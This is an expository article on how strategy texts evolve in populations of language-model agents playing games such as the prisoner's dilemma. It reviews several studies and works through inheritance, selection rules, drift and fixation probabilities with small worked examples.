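# Cultural evolution of strategies in populations of language-model agents

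## What evolves when language-model agents are replaced in generations

Since 2023 researchers have run computer experiments modeled on biological evolution. They start with a population of agents, each an instance of a large language model (a program that produces text, such as Claude or ChatGPT) with its own written instructions. The agents play a game or work at a task for points. The researchers then replace the lowest-scoring agents with new ones, whose instructions derive from those of the agents that scored well. The instructions have usually changed after many such cycles, and the researchers want to know in what direction and why.

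### One generation of four agents

A small invented population is enough to show the procedure. Agents W, X, Y and Z all run on the same model and differ only in one sentence of instructions:

- W: "Always share."
- X: "Always keep."
- Y: "Share first, then do whatever the partner did in the round before."
- Z: "Share, unless the partner kept in both of the last two rounds."

Each agent plays six rounds with every other agent. In each round, both partners simultaneously choose whether to share or keep, and their choices together determine the points each receives. Each cell lists the points for the agent on the left, followed by the points for its partner.

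| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

X takes 5 points from W in each of the six rounds. Against Y, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, because Y starts to keep as well. After every agent has played every other, X has 54 points, Y has 41, Z has 40 and W has 36. The researchers remove Z and W, and X and Y survive. An agent's fitness is the total score used for this selection.

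To fill the two empty places, the researchers show the model the sentences of X and Y and ask it to write a new strategy from them. This request is called the revision prompt, and it acts like mutation in biology. Suppose they ask twice, and the model writes "Share until the partner keeps once, then keep every time" and "Keep in the first round, then copy the partner's last move". These two newcomers bring the population back to four, which completes one generation. A run is a series of generations that starts from a fresh population.

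X earned 30 of its 54 points against W, which is gone in the second generation. If the new four agents play the same six rounds, Y comes first with 38 points and X comes last with 26, although the wording of both strategies is unchanged. An agent's fitness depends on which other agents are in the population, so a strategy text can do well for a while by exploiting others and then fail when it has driven them out.

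### Why the evolving thing is text

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, samples a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In these experiments, the weights stay fixed across all generations.

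A prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model. A system prompt consists of instructions at the start of the prompt that apply to everything the agent does afterwards.

A language model draws each token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often, as Vallinder and Hughes explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). A token that has probability *p* at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Vallinder and Hughes used a temperature of 0.8, so agents that receive the same request for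 a strategy can produce different ones.

All the agents in such a population share the same weights, so any lasting difference between them must come from the text they are given. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), agents differ only in their system prompts, and a new agent inherits nothing else. Vallinder and Hughes gave every agent the same system prompt, which contained the rules, and repeated each agent's own one-sentence strategy at every decision. Suzuki (2023), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, used short personality descriptions. "Strategy text" here means any heritable text that makes one agent differ from another.

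### Culture and the conditions for evolution

The evolution is cultural because agents inherit material from other agents through language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition as typical. They define culture as information that can affect individuals' behaviour and that they acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other social learning. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) keep nearly all of this definition but refer only to "other individuals", so a program that takes its strategy from another program also has culture.

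Whether culture in this sense evolves by natural selection depends on conditions from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, individuals differ in form and behaviour. Second, individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, how much parents contribute to later generations correlates with how much their offspring do, or in Lewontin's shorter phrase, fitness is heritable. A population evolves while all three hold, and Lewontin stated explicitly that the inheritance could be cultural as well as genetic. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter, quotes a 1985 version in which Lewontin calls the three conditions necessary and sufficient.

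Writers on culture usually shorten the list to variation, transmission and selection, and the loop has all three. The variation is in the four different sentences that W, X, Y and Z start with. Transmission happens when the model reads the survivors' sentences and writes new ones from them. Selection happens when Z and W are removed for their low scores.

The short list is a little too easy to satisfy, though. Lewontin's third principle requires that new agents tend to score like the agents they came from, as well as inherit their text. If the model rewrote "Always keep" so freely that the new agent shared half the time, text would still pass from one generation to the next, but selection would have almost no cumulative effect. Whether an experiment meets the conditions therefore depends partly on its revision prompt.

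Cultural inheritance can also draw on more kinds of sources than genetic inheritance. Mesoudi (2024) points out in *Cultural Evolution* that people learn from teachers, peers and books as well as from their parents. A new agent may likewise draw on text from one survivor or several.

Lewontin came to doubt that the scheme suits human culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction and natural selection, and that a Darwinian account leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain cultural change. This objection hardly applies within the experiments, because the researchers built the reproduction and selection themselves, with code that adds up the points and deletes the losers. It matters much more to anyone who wants to treat the loop as a model of a society.

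### The prisoner's dilemma

W, X, Y and Z are playing the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other. The table uses the game's usual points, and Axelrod-Python's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament* lists the same four pairs. Game theorists call these points payoffs, and they call sharing "cooperating" and keeping "defecting".

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A situation like this, in which each individual gains by defecting but everyone loses if all do so, is called a social dilemma.

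Repetition changes the arithmetic, because a strategy can now make today's choice depend on what the partner did yesterday. Take a partner who plays like Y, a strategy that game theorists know as tit for tat, and let *w* be the probability that one more round follows the present one. A player who always cooperates with this partner can expect

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

points. A player who always defects gets 5 points once and then 1 point a round, which comes to

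5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

The first sum is larger whenever *w* is above one half, which means the partners can expect more than two rounds together. Constant defection is then no longer the best reply to every partner. It is still the best reply to X, which never cooperates, so no strategy is best against every partner.

If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Vallinder and Hughes therefore did not tell their agents how many rounds there would be. Their agents played a donor game, in which the same two partners never meet twice, so they have to rely on reputation instead of shared history.

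### Retraining, transmission chains and prompt optimisation

The loop changes the agents' strategy texts but leaves the model's weights alone. People also speak of AI models "evolving" when a company releases a new version, but that involves retraining, which changes the weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classes the training of a single model as "developmental optimisation" rather than a population process, and reserves evolutionary terms for whole trained models and their descendants, which companies copy, modify, deploy or abandon. That may well be evolution too, but its unit is a model, while the unit in the loop is a few sentences of text. Experimenters have a practical reason to keep the model fixed during a run, because if the provider altered it halfway through, the agents might behave differently for reasons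 unrelated to their strategy texts. Pilgrim and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cite a statement by its maker, Anthropic, that the underlying model will stay constant for its lifetime.

A transmission chain has inheritance but no selection. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), Perez and colleagues had each agent in a network write a story. Every agent then received its neighbours' stories and an instruction, such as to combine two of them into a new one. Nobody scored the stories or removed any agents, so any trend must come from the rewriting and the shape of the network. The same kind of trend can arise in a population under selection, where it is easy to mistake for an effect of selection.

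Prompt optimisation is the method closest to this loop, and its steps are almost the same. Engineers often use it to breed a better prompt for a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the method in biological terms: prompts are "genes", a fitness function selects which survive, and a language model merges two parents or varies one. The purpose is different, and in most cases so is the source of the score. An engineer fixes a target in advance and keeps the winning prompt. In a population of agents that play each other, an agent's score depends on which other agents are present, as X's did when W disappeared, and researchers study how the whole population changes.

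Pilgrim and colleagues write that selection in their experiment emerges from market dynamics and not from a specified fitness function. This is only partly convincing, because their agents solve arithmetic problems separately, and the researchers themselves set the payments, the fines and the rule that the most profitable agents become parents. Profit therefore serves as a fitness function, even if no agent ever learns of it.

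### From Axelrod's tournaments to language models

Computer tournaments between strategies go back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 62, from six countries. Tit for tat, the simplest program in the first tournament, won both. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the second tournament from the original code and confirmed that tit for tat was a leading strategy, but found that other entries do better when there is noise or the field is more varied.

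People had written all of those programs, and the programs did not evolve during the tournaments. *Evolving New Strategies* (Axelrod, 1987) used simulated evolution to produce strategies. A round of the game has four possible outcomes, so the last three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. Axelrod wrote each strategy as a string with one letter for each history, C for cooperate or D for defect, plus six letters for the imaginary rounds before the first. These 70 letters allow about 10²¹ strategies, too many to try one by one. Each run lasted 50 generations, with twenty strings in each generation. The strings that did better in play had more offspring, and each offspring combined pieces of two parents, with an occasional letter flipped at random.

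The present procedure resembles Axelrod's, with sentences in place of the strings and a language model in place of the random flip. These are large changes. Each letter in Axelrod's string fixes one move exactly, while a model has to interpret a sentence before it becomes a move. A random flip also favours no particular strategy, which is hard to assume of a model whose training data include so much human writing about fairness and trust.

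Experiments with small neural networks that learned to communicate came between the two. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) describes a population in which researchers periodically replaced some networks with untrained ones, choosing which to remove at random, by age or by lowest fitness. The new networks had to learn the shared language through training, which stored the population's culture in their weights.

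The newer work takes its vocabulary from *Machine culture*, in which Brinkmann and colleagues use the term for culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that machines now affect variation, transmission and selection. The Go program AlphaGo produced moves that people had not thought of, chatbots pass on what others have written, and recommender systems influence which songs or opinions spread. People also select among machines by comparing, modifying and eventually dropping them. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) still draws on this framework, and Vallinder and Hughes present their experiment as a way of realising it.

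Suzuki's preprint, from October 2023, is among the earliest cases of a language-model population under selection. Personality descriptions served as genes, and a language model translated each one into a fixed strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes ran twelve agents for ten generations, keeping the better-performing half each time, on three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the agents are simulated users, and the less successful ones adopt the approach of peers with higher payoffs. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues dropped the fixed cull and removed an agent only when it went bankrupt.

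## What is inherited, and how text becomes behaviour

A strategy text such as "Share first, then do whatever the partner did in the round before" affects the score only when a language model reads it and chooses moves, or when a program written from it runs. Biologists make a similar distinction between genotype, the material that an organism passes on, and phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from it. Selection acts on behaviour, because points depend on behaviour, but new agents receive only text. If the same text leads to different behaviour in parent and offspring, the parent's success predicts the offspring's poorly.

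### Four heritable units

Experimenters have used heritable units that range from a pair of labels to an entire system prompt.

| Heritable unit | What a new agent receives | What arises afresh | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence strategy (Vallinder and Hughes) | A new sentence, which the model writes after seeing the survivors' sentences and scores | Brief reasoning and a donation, at every move | The sentence, the reasoning and the donations |
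| Ten-word character description (Suzuki) | The parent's sentence, usually unchanged | A list of 16 moves, once for each new sentence | The sentence and the complete list |
| Whole system prompt (Pilgrim and colleagues) | A rewritten version of one parent's prompt | The working and the answer, in every round | The prompt and the transcripts |
| Two labels, for model and attitude (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*) | The labels | A random draw from a stock of strategies that the model wrote in advance | The strategy in words and its code |

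In the donor game, the prompt for each donation contains the agent's one-sentence strategy, its partner's recent record, both agents' resources and an instruction to think briefly, step by step, about how the strategy applies. Some strategies leave the agent little to work out. One first-generation GPT-4o agent, for example, wrote that it would donate 20% in the first round. But a tenth-generation Gemini 1.5 Flash agent wrote "Start with a moderate donation", so it had to decide each time what "moderate" meant.

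A text can also contain parts that have no effect. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent in the tenth generation had an instruction to increase its donations in the last 14% of rounds. As Vallinder and Hughes note, the agents never knew how many rounds remained, so the instruction never applied. New agents could still inherit it, but selection could not favour or remove it for its effect on play.

A whole system prompt carries more information. In the study by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so the prompt had to guide them in every round. The evolved prompts include "Double-check your calculations" and "Do not write a single word", and a reader can often guess from such lines how an agent will work. The researchers published all the prompts and transcripts, so readers can check their guesses.

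Agents inherit the least when they copy only labels. The simulated users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour* tell each other which model they use and whether they asked it for a collective or a selfish strategy, but they don't share the strategy itself because they seldom know it. A user who copies a successful peer's labels gets a random strategy from the 512 that the peer's model wrote for that attitude and game. The three models and two attitudes give six heritable types, and an unusually good strategy cannot spread beyond the agent that has it.

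### A ten-word character as a gene

Suzuki and Takaya Arita published the full version of their study in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. The study is worth following in detail because an agent's whole behaviour fits into 16 letters. The published version has 15 runs, up from ten in Suzuki's 2023 preprint, and adds a control model without language and a test of how consistently a sentence produces behaviour.

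Each of the 30 agents had one English sentence of about ten words that described its character. ChatGPT wrote seven such sentences for the first generation, ranging from selfish to cooperative. To turn a sentence into behaviour, Suzuki and Arita asked Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a person with that character. The prompt gave the payoffs in dollars, called the two options "Strategy A" and "Strategy B", and listed what both players had done in the last two rounds. Two players with two options over two rounds have 2⁴ = 16 possible histories. The researchers asked for the next move after each history and recorded the answers as a string of 16 Cs and Ds, like Axelrod's strings. If the model still gave no clear answer after ten retries, they filled in a random letter.

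One of the sentences was "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." For a history in which both players defected and then only the partner cooperated, the model answered "I choose Strategy B", which meant defection. Suzuki and Arita stored the model's answers for each sentence and reused them whenever the same sentence occurred, so every agent with this sentence intended to defect after this history.

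In each generation, every agent played every other agent for 20 rounds. Mutual cooperation was worth 4 points instead of the usual 3, and noise reversed 5% of the moves. Agents then had offspring in proportion to their average payoff. Each offspring's sentence had a 5% chance of revision, in which Llama was prompted to rephrase part of it in a more cooperative or more selfish tone, chosen at random. The sentence above became "Collaborative spirit with a dash of self-motivation." A run lasted 1,000 generations, so a population of 30 had about 1,500 revisions.

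To test whether the sentences control behaviour, Suzuki and Arita generated 50 rows for each of the seven starting sentences. Llama's behaviour varied in the expected direction, with cooperation in about 10% of moves under the most selfish sentence and about 70% under the most cooperative one. The model also tended to cooperate more after histories that contained more cooperation. The prompt may partly explain why even the most cooperative sentence led to defection in about 30% of moves, because the version printed in the preprint tells the model to maximise its own money regardless of the other player's.

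Across the 15 evolutionary runs, agents cooperated in 31% of moves on average, and the most common level was about 18%. More cooperative characters occasionally interrupted long selfish phases. In the run that Suzuki and Arita describe in most detail, cooperation stayed near 5% until about generation 300, while the dominant sentence was "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely", whose row had a single C. Cooperation then rose to about 55%, fell to 40% and reached about 75% around generation 850, when the dominant sentence was "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success", whose row had ten Cs. By generation 900 cooperation was down to 15%, after agents with the sentence "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs" had spread.

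Suzuki and Arita say this last character almost always defects. Yet the row they print for it has six Cs and is identical to the row for a milder sentence, "Values collaboration for personal gain and growth". One of the rows may be a misprint.

In the control model, the 16 letters themselves were the gene, and a mutation flipped a randomly chosen letter once or twice. Cooperation averaged 50%. These populations changed more gradually than those whose genes were sentences, which tended to stay the same for long periods and then shift suddenly. Suzuki and Arita's explanation, which seems right, is that a new phrase can change many or few of the 16 moves, while a flip changes only one.

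The gap between 31% and 50% is harder to interpret. Random flips would produce rows that are half Cs even without selection, so the control populations may have cooperated more just because of how they mutated. Llama's translation, by contrast, leaned towards defection from the start. The control model changes both the translation and the kind of mutation, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

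Suzuki and Arita also averaged behaviour over all agents whose sentences contained a particular word, for words that appeared in the genes of at least 500 agents. Many of the results were predictable. Agents with "gently" cooperated in about 80% of moves, and agents with "trampling" spent 83% of their rounds in mutual defection. But "caring" and "genuinely" were among the five words with the highest rates of successful exploitation, in which the agent defects while its partner cooperates. This happened in about a quarter of the rounds played by agents with those words. Such agents had sentences like "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings," which might lead a reader to expect a pleasant partner.

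### Boldness, vengefulness and conversation

In Suzuki and Arita's study, the text affects behaviour only through 16 stored letters. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) has the model act out each agent's character in a conversation, where the agent can do far more. Seven GPT-4 agents play a game adapted from a 1986 model by Axelrod. Each agent either takes a test, scoring 50 points on average, or cheats, scoring about 30 more. All the agents then learn who cheated and take turns discussing the scores. During the discussion, an agent can punish another by name, which deducts 20 points from its own score and 90 from the target's.

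In the simpler version, an agent's character was two numbers from 1 to 7, one for boldness and one for vengefulness, given in its prompt with a description of each trait. Before introducing selection, Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten rounds with agents whose values for both traits were between 5 and 7. In one round everyone punished everyone else, and in two others nobody punished at all. The temperature was 0, so the differences did not come from ordinary random sampling of words. Test scores, the exact trait values and the order of speakers could all have changed the discussion.

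The discussions also produced rules about punishment. Where nearly all the agents had cheated, they punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that this disturbed the order. Horiguchi and colleagues count this as a metanorm, Axelrod's word for a norm about enforcing norms. Unlike Axelrod's metanorm, which called for punishing people who let cheats go free, this one protected the cheats.

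In the evolutionary version, the two highest-scoring agents each left two copies in the next generation, the middle three left one each, and the lowest two left none. One randomly chosen agent then received a new random value for one of its traits. Over 40 generations the initially scattered population converged, and its average circled around moderate boldness and vengefulness. Punishment first increased and then settled.

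They then replaced the numbers with personalities of about ten words, which the model wrote and rephrased. Five runs, again of 40 generations each, ended quite differently. In one run a large share of the agents cheated, while in two others cheats disappeared quickly. The personalities within a population never became identical. Horiguchi and colleagues report no neutral condition, and five runs are too few to tell whether selection or an early accident caused the differences. Free text also made the results harder to read. Two numbers can be plotted directly on a seven-by-seven grid, but a personality must first be converted into a long vector and then reduced to two dimensions.

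### Strategies in words, then in code

Using a language model to choose every move is slow and expensive, and the model may not play well. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models that chose one move at a time failed to notice that an opponent was copying them. In the paper's own method, a model first receives the rules and an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and writes a strategy in ordinary language. A model then translates this description into a Python function, which takes the history of the game and returns a move. The function plays the game without a language model.

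They had two 2024 models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each write 25 strategies per attitude for each of three prompt styles. Many of the resulting programs could detect simple patterns in an opponent's play, which the models had struggled to do when choosing move by move.

The two-step method requires far fewer answers from the model than having it choose every move. If 75 strategies all play each other, there are 75 × 74 / 2 = 2,775 matches. With 1,000 rounds per match and two players, one tournament has 5.55 million moves, and Willis and colleagues ran 20 tournaments. A model that chose each move would have to answer 111 million times. With the basic prompt, the two-step method needs about 150 answers, one description and one program per strategy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* could use 9,216 strategies and populations of 512 for the same reason.

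People can inspect the programs before running them, and sometimes predict what a whole group will do. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one selfish strategy for a public goods game, in which the group doubles and shares out whatever its members contribute. The program defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it may cooperate, but only if at least two opponents cooperated in the round before. In a group of agents that all run this program, nobody ever cooperates because nobody cooperates first, even though the program's description mentions gathering information and adjusting to others. For small games, a computer can check every possible case. The researchers tested every program against all 5,461 histories of opponents' play that can arise in a four-player game of seven rounds.

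The drawback is that the program cannot revise its strategy during a game. It responds to other agents' actions only through the conditions the model wrote beforehand. An agent that reasons before each move might detect an unusual situation and treat it as an exception.

Translation into code can also introduce errors, which researchers handle differently. Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o code both models' strategies, so that they were comparing strategies and not programming skills. They fixed bugs by hand if the intention was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated a new one. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour*, each model coded its own strategies. If a program crashed, the researchers had the model translate the same description again, but they kept programs that ran with faulty logic, since such mistakes are part of how the model behaves. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in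 *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the 2025 method with four newer models, which also coded their own strategies. Strategies that did not run had to be generated again. Keeping faulty logic is more realistic, but it means that a person who approves a strategy from its description may be approving something the program does not do.

The heritable unit in all three studies is still a label. The researchers had the models write all the strategies before evolution began, partly because running unchecked new code is unsafe, and no text changes during a run. How much selection can achieve therefore depends on how closely the labels match behaviour, which varies. ChatGPT-4o's "cooperative" and "neutral" strategies both cooperated in at least 99% of moves when they met each other. When two labels produce nearly the same behaviour, which one takes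 over depends mostly on drift.

The same label can also stand for very different behaviour in different models. Zúñiga Bolívar found that when aggressive strategies played each other, those of Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 41% of moves and those of GPT-5.4 Mini in 0.6%. This is a good reason to make the model part of the heritable type, as *Evaluating Collective Behaviour* does. That study also varied the wording of each attitude, using four synonyms. In a game about a shared resource, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

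### Why resampling weakens inheritance

Suppose that a model, given a certain sentence and a certain history, cooperates with probability *p*. If it answers twice independently, the two answers agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This is 82% if *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, but only 50% if *p* is 0.5. In the test with 50 rows per sentence, Suzuki and Arita found that characters between the extremes gave the least consistent behaviour. A parent and an offspring with the same ambivalent sentence could play quite differently if each had its own row.

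Suzuki and Arita avoided this by storing one row per sentence, so an offspring with an unchanged sentence plays exactly like its parent. But the stored row is a single random draw, kept permanently. A sentence therefore spreads through the population together with its particular row, and the same sentence with a different row might have died out within a few generations.

Suzuki and Arita take the same shortcut further in a later paper, *Evolutionary ecology of words* (2025), where the gene is the name of an animal. When two agents meet, the program asks a language model which animal is stronger and changes the loser's word to the winner's. It stores the answer and reuses it whenever the same two words meet, so a whale that has once beaten an eagle always beats eagles. Suzuki and Arita acknowledge that deciding each contest by a single answer may have made identical words spread quickly.

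Most other experiments let the behaviour vary each time, which is more natural but weakens the effect of selection. If differences in text account for 40% of the variance in a population's scores, and luck in sampling accounts for the rest, biologists would say that the score has a heritability of 40%. If the survivors then scored 10 points above the average, new agents with the same texts will score only about 4 points above it on average, because the other 6 points were luck. At a heritability of zero, removing the lowest scorers would never improve the population. Longer games raise heritability by averaging out luck. If the luck in each decision is independent, its variance in an agent's average score is inversely proportional to the number of decisions.

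When agents inherit a label, resampling is part of the design. Each agent in the 2025 study draws one of its attitude's 25 programs at random before every match, and some of these programs are much better than others. Willis and colleagues chose random draws because they wanted to measure each attitude's typical behaviour, without selection acting on individual strategies. This suits their question, but it also means that an attitude can take over the population without any of its strategies improving.

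Small revisions to a text can also have large effects on behaviour, even if its meaning stays the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described the same character, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, in a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that two GPT-5.2 agents playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list, averaged over 30 runs each. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change of layout shifted cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, so the two agents' reactions to each other made the difference much larger.

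A revision prompt can easily cause such a change by accident. The one Pilgrim and colleagues used explicitly allows the model to alter the structure of a system prompt, so a paragraph may become a list while its content stays much the same. The effect of layout varies by model. The largest difference between any two layouts was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 for DeepSeek-v3.2.

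## Who survives and who is copied

In the first section's invented population, the researchers kept X (54 points) and Y (41) and removed Z (40) and W (36). Under some other rules, the same scores would probably let W leave offspring, while X might disappear. Experiments with language-model agents have used at least five replacement rules. The choice of rule affects how quickly a population changes, how much of the change is due to chance, and whether an agent gains by harming others.

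### Five replacement rules

The simplest rule is to keep the top half of the agents, as in the example above. When Vallinder and Hughes used this rule, each of the six newcomers saw the strategies and scores of all six survivors, so no newcomer had a single parent. Survivors kept their own strategies but had to finish in the top half again to stay for another generation.

Copying in proportion to fitness leaves more to chance. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, illustrate it with a roulette wheel on which each agent has a field as large as its fitness. Each spin picks one parent, and the probability that it picks agent *i* is

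fitness of agent *i* / total fitness of all agents.

The four scores add up to 171, so X gets 32% of the wheel and W gets 21%. Four spins produce the next generation, which replaces all four parents. Although X scored highest, it has a 22% chance of leaving no offspring, and W has a 61% chance of leaving at least one. Suzuki and Arita replaced all 30 of their agents this way in every generation.

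The Moran process replaces one agent at a time. After all the agents play, a single spin of the wheel picks one to copy. The program then replaces a random agent, whatever its score, with the copy. X is as likely to be removed as W, so its only advantage is its larger field on the wheel. Willis and colleagues used populations of 12 and repeated these steps until all the agents had the same attitude.

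Under the Fermi rule, agents imitate each other and nobody leaves. Each agent looks at one randomly chosen peer and adopts the peer's heritable type with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × payoff gap)),

where the payoff gap is the peer's payoff minus the agent's own, and *β* sets the strength of selection. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco borrowed this function from statistical physics in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006). If the payoffs are equal, *p* is one half. An agent can also copy a peer that did worse, though with a probability below one half. For any two agents, the probability that the first copies the second and the probability that the second copies the first add up to 1. On average, then, half the population copies somebody in each generation, however strong selection is. Selection affects only whom they copy. The 512 simulated users in *Evaluating Collective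 Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* follow this rule.

A bankruptcy rule removes any agent whose balance falls below zero, instead of comparing agents' scores to decide who leaves. Suppose W, X, Y and Z each start with 20 points and give up 45 points per generation to stay in the game. With the scores above, X gains 9 points a generation, Y loses 4, Z loses 5 and W loses 9. W's balance falls to 11, then 2, then −7, so W leaves after the third generation. Pilgrim and colleagues used this rule and drew a parent for each replacement at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round played.

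Choosing parents by average profit favours lucky newcomers. If a right answer always earns the same amount, a newcomer with one right answer has the same average profit as an agent that has answered correctly for 20 rounds.

| Rule | Population | Turnover | Who can be a parent | Do survivors persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (Vallinder and Hughes) | 12 | 6 per generation | All six survivors together | Yes, while they stay in the top half |
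| Roulette wheel (Suzuki and Arita) | 30 | 30 per generation | Any agent, in proportion to average payoff | No, only their offspring |
| Moran process (Willis and colleagues) | 12 | 1 per step | Any agent, in proportion to total payoff | Yes, until chance removes them |
| Fermi rule (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour*) | 512 | No removals; on average 256 agents copy a peer per generation | Any agent that a peer happens to look at | Yes, but their labels can change |
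| Bankruptcy (Pilgrim and colleagues) | 20 | Varies; on average 0.74 or 1.99 per round, depending on the market | One of the five most profitable survivors | Yes, while they stay solvent |

### How much a better score counts

When researchers keep the top half, only the order of the scores matters. Z missed survival by one point, and the result would have been the same if it had missed by 30. Small accidents can therefore decide whether an agent near the middle survives. Vallinder and Hughes removed one such accident. Agents who received a donation in the last round ended up richer than those who had just given one, so every generation played the whole game twice, with each agent receiving in the last round of one game.

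The roulette wheel and the Moran process depend on the ratios between scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. Adding 100 points to every score, however, shrinks X's share of the wheel from 32% to 27% and raises W's from 21% to 24%, although X is still 18 points ahead. A large baseline payoff for every agent therefore weakens selection.

Under the Fermi rule, by contrast, adding a constant to every payoff has no effect, while multiplying the payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying *β* by that factor (*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, 2008). A value of *β* therefore means little without the scale of the payoffs. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour*, *β* is 1 and payoffs run from 0 for the worst possible total to 1 for the best. Two payoffs can differ by at most 1, so *p* always lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

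In the small example, each agent plays 18 rounds and can score at most 90 points, so X's score becomes 0.6 and W's becomes 0.4. If W looks at X, it copies X with probability 55%. If X looks at W, it copies W with probability 45%. With the raw scores and the same *β*, the gap would be 18, and W would copy X almost every time it looked at X.

Even a slight preference for copying the better type can have a large effect over many generations. If one type has a steady lead of 0.1, agents of the other type copy it in 52.5% of comparisons, and the reverse happens in 47.5%. In a large population, this difference raises the better type's share from 10% to 90% in about 90 generations, and the simulations ran for 2,000. The researchers also tried *β* values of 0.25 and 4, which change the largest possible *p* to 56% and 98%.

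Bankruptcy removes agents that fail to cover their costs, whatever their rank. Rank affects only which agents become parents. If all the agents cover their costs, none are removed and no new text enters the population. Keeping the top half, by contrast, removes half the agents even when all of them do well.

### Chance in a population of twelve

Chance affects which agents leave offspring even when all are equally good, and in a finite population these chance effects accumulate. Biologists call the resulting change drift. If nothing introduces new types, one type eventually fills the whole population, an outcome called fixation.

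The Moran process is simple enough to calculate how often a better type wins. Suppose that four of 12 agents are of type A, and that A's fitness is always *r* = 1.1 times that of the other type. The number of As rises if the wheel picks an A and the random removal hits one of the others:

(4 × 1.1) / (4 × 1.1 + 8) × 8/12 ≈ 24%.

The number of As falls with a probability of about 22% and stays the same with a probability of about 55%, because the new agent is often the same type as the one it replaces. A step up is exactly *r* times as likely as a step down, however many As there are.

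This gives the probability of fixation. Let *φ*ᵢ be the probability that A takes over when it has *i* copies. Since steps up are *r* times as likely as steps down, each additional copy adds 1/*r* times as much to this probability as the copy before it. All these additions together must take the probability from 0 with no copies to 1 with *N* copies. They form a geometric series, whose sum gives

*φ*ᵢ = (1 − *r*⁻ⁱ) / (1 − *r*⁻ᴺ).

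If *r* is 1, all the additions are equal and the probability is *i*/*N*. Four agents out of 12 therefore take over in 33% of runs if they have no advantage. They take over in about 47% if their fitness is 10% higher, and in about 22% if the others have the 10% advantage. With the same advantage, 40 agents out of 120 would take over in 98% of runs.

Willis and colleagues use the neutral value as their baseline. An attitude held by eight of 12 agents at the start should take over in two thirds of runs even if it doesn't affect the score, so taking over in most runs would not be evidence of an advantage. When four of the 12 agents are of a neutral type, drift takes an average of 86 replacements before the type either takes over or dies out.

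Traulsen and Hauert show that the same formula, with *r* = exp(*βd*), holds for the Fermi rule if agents update one at a time and the payoff gap *d* is constant. A gap of 0.1 at *β* = 1 gives an *r* of about 1.1.

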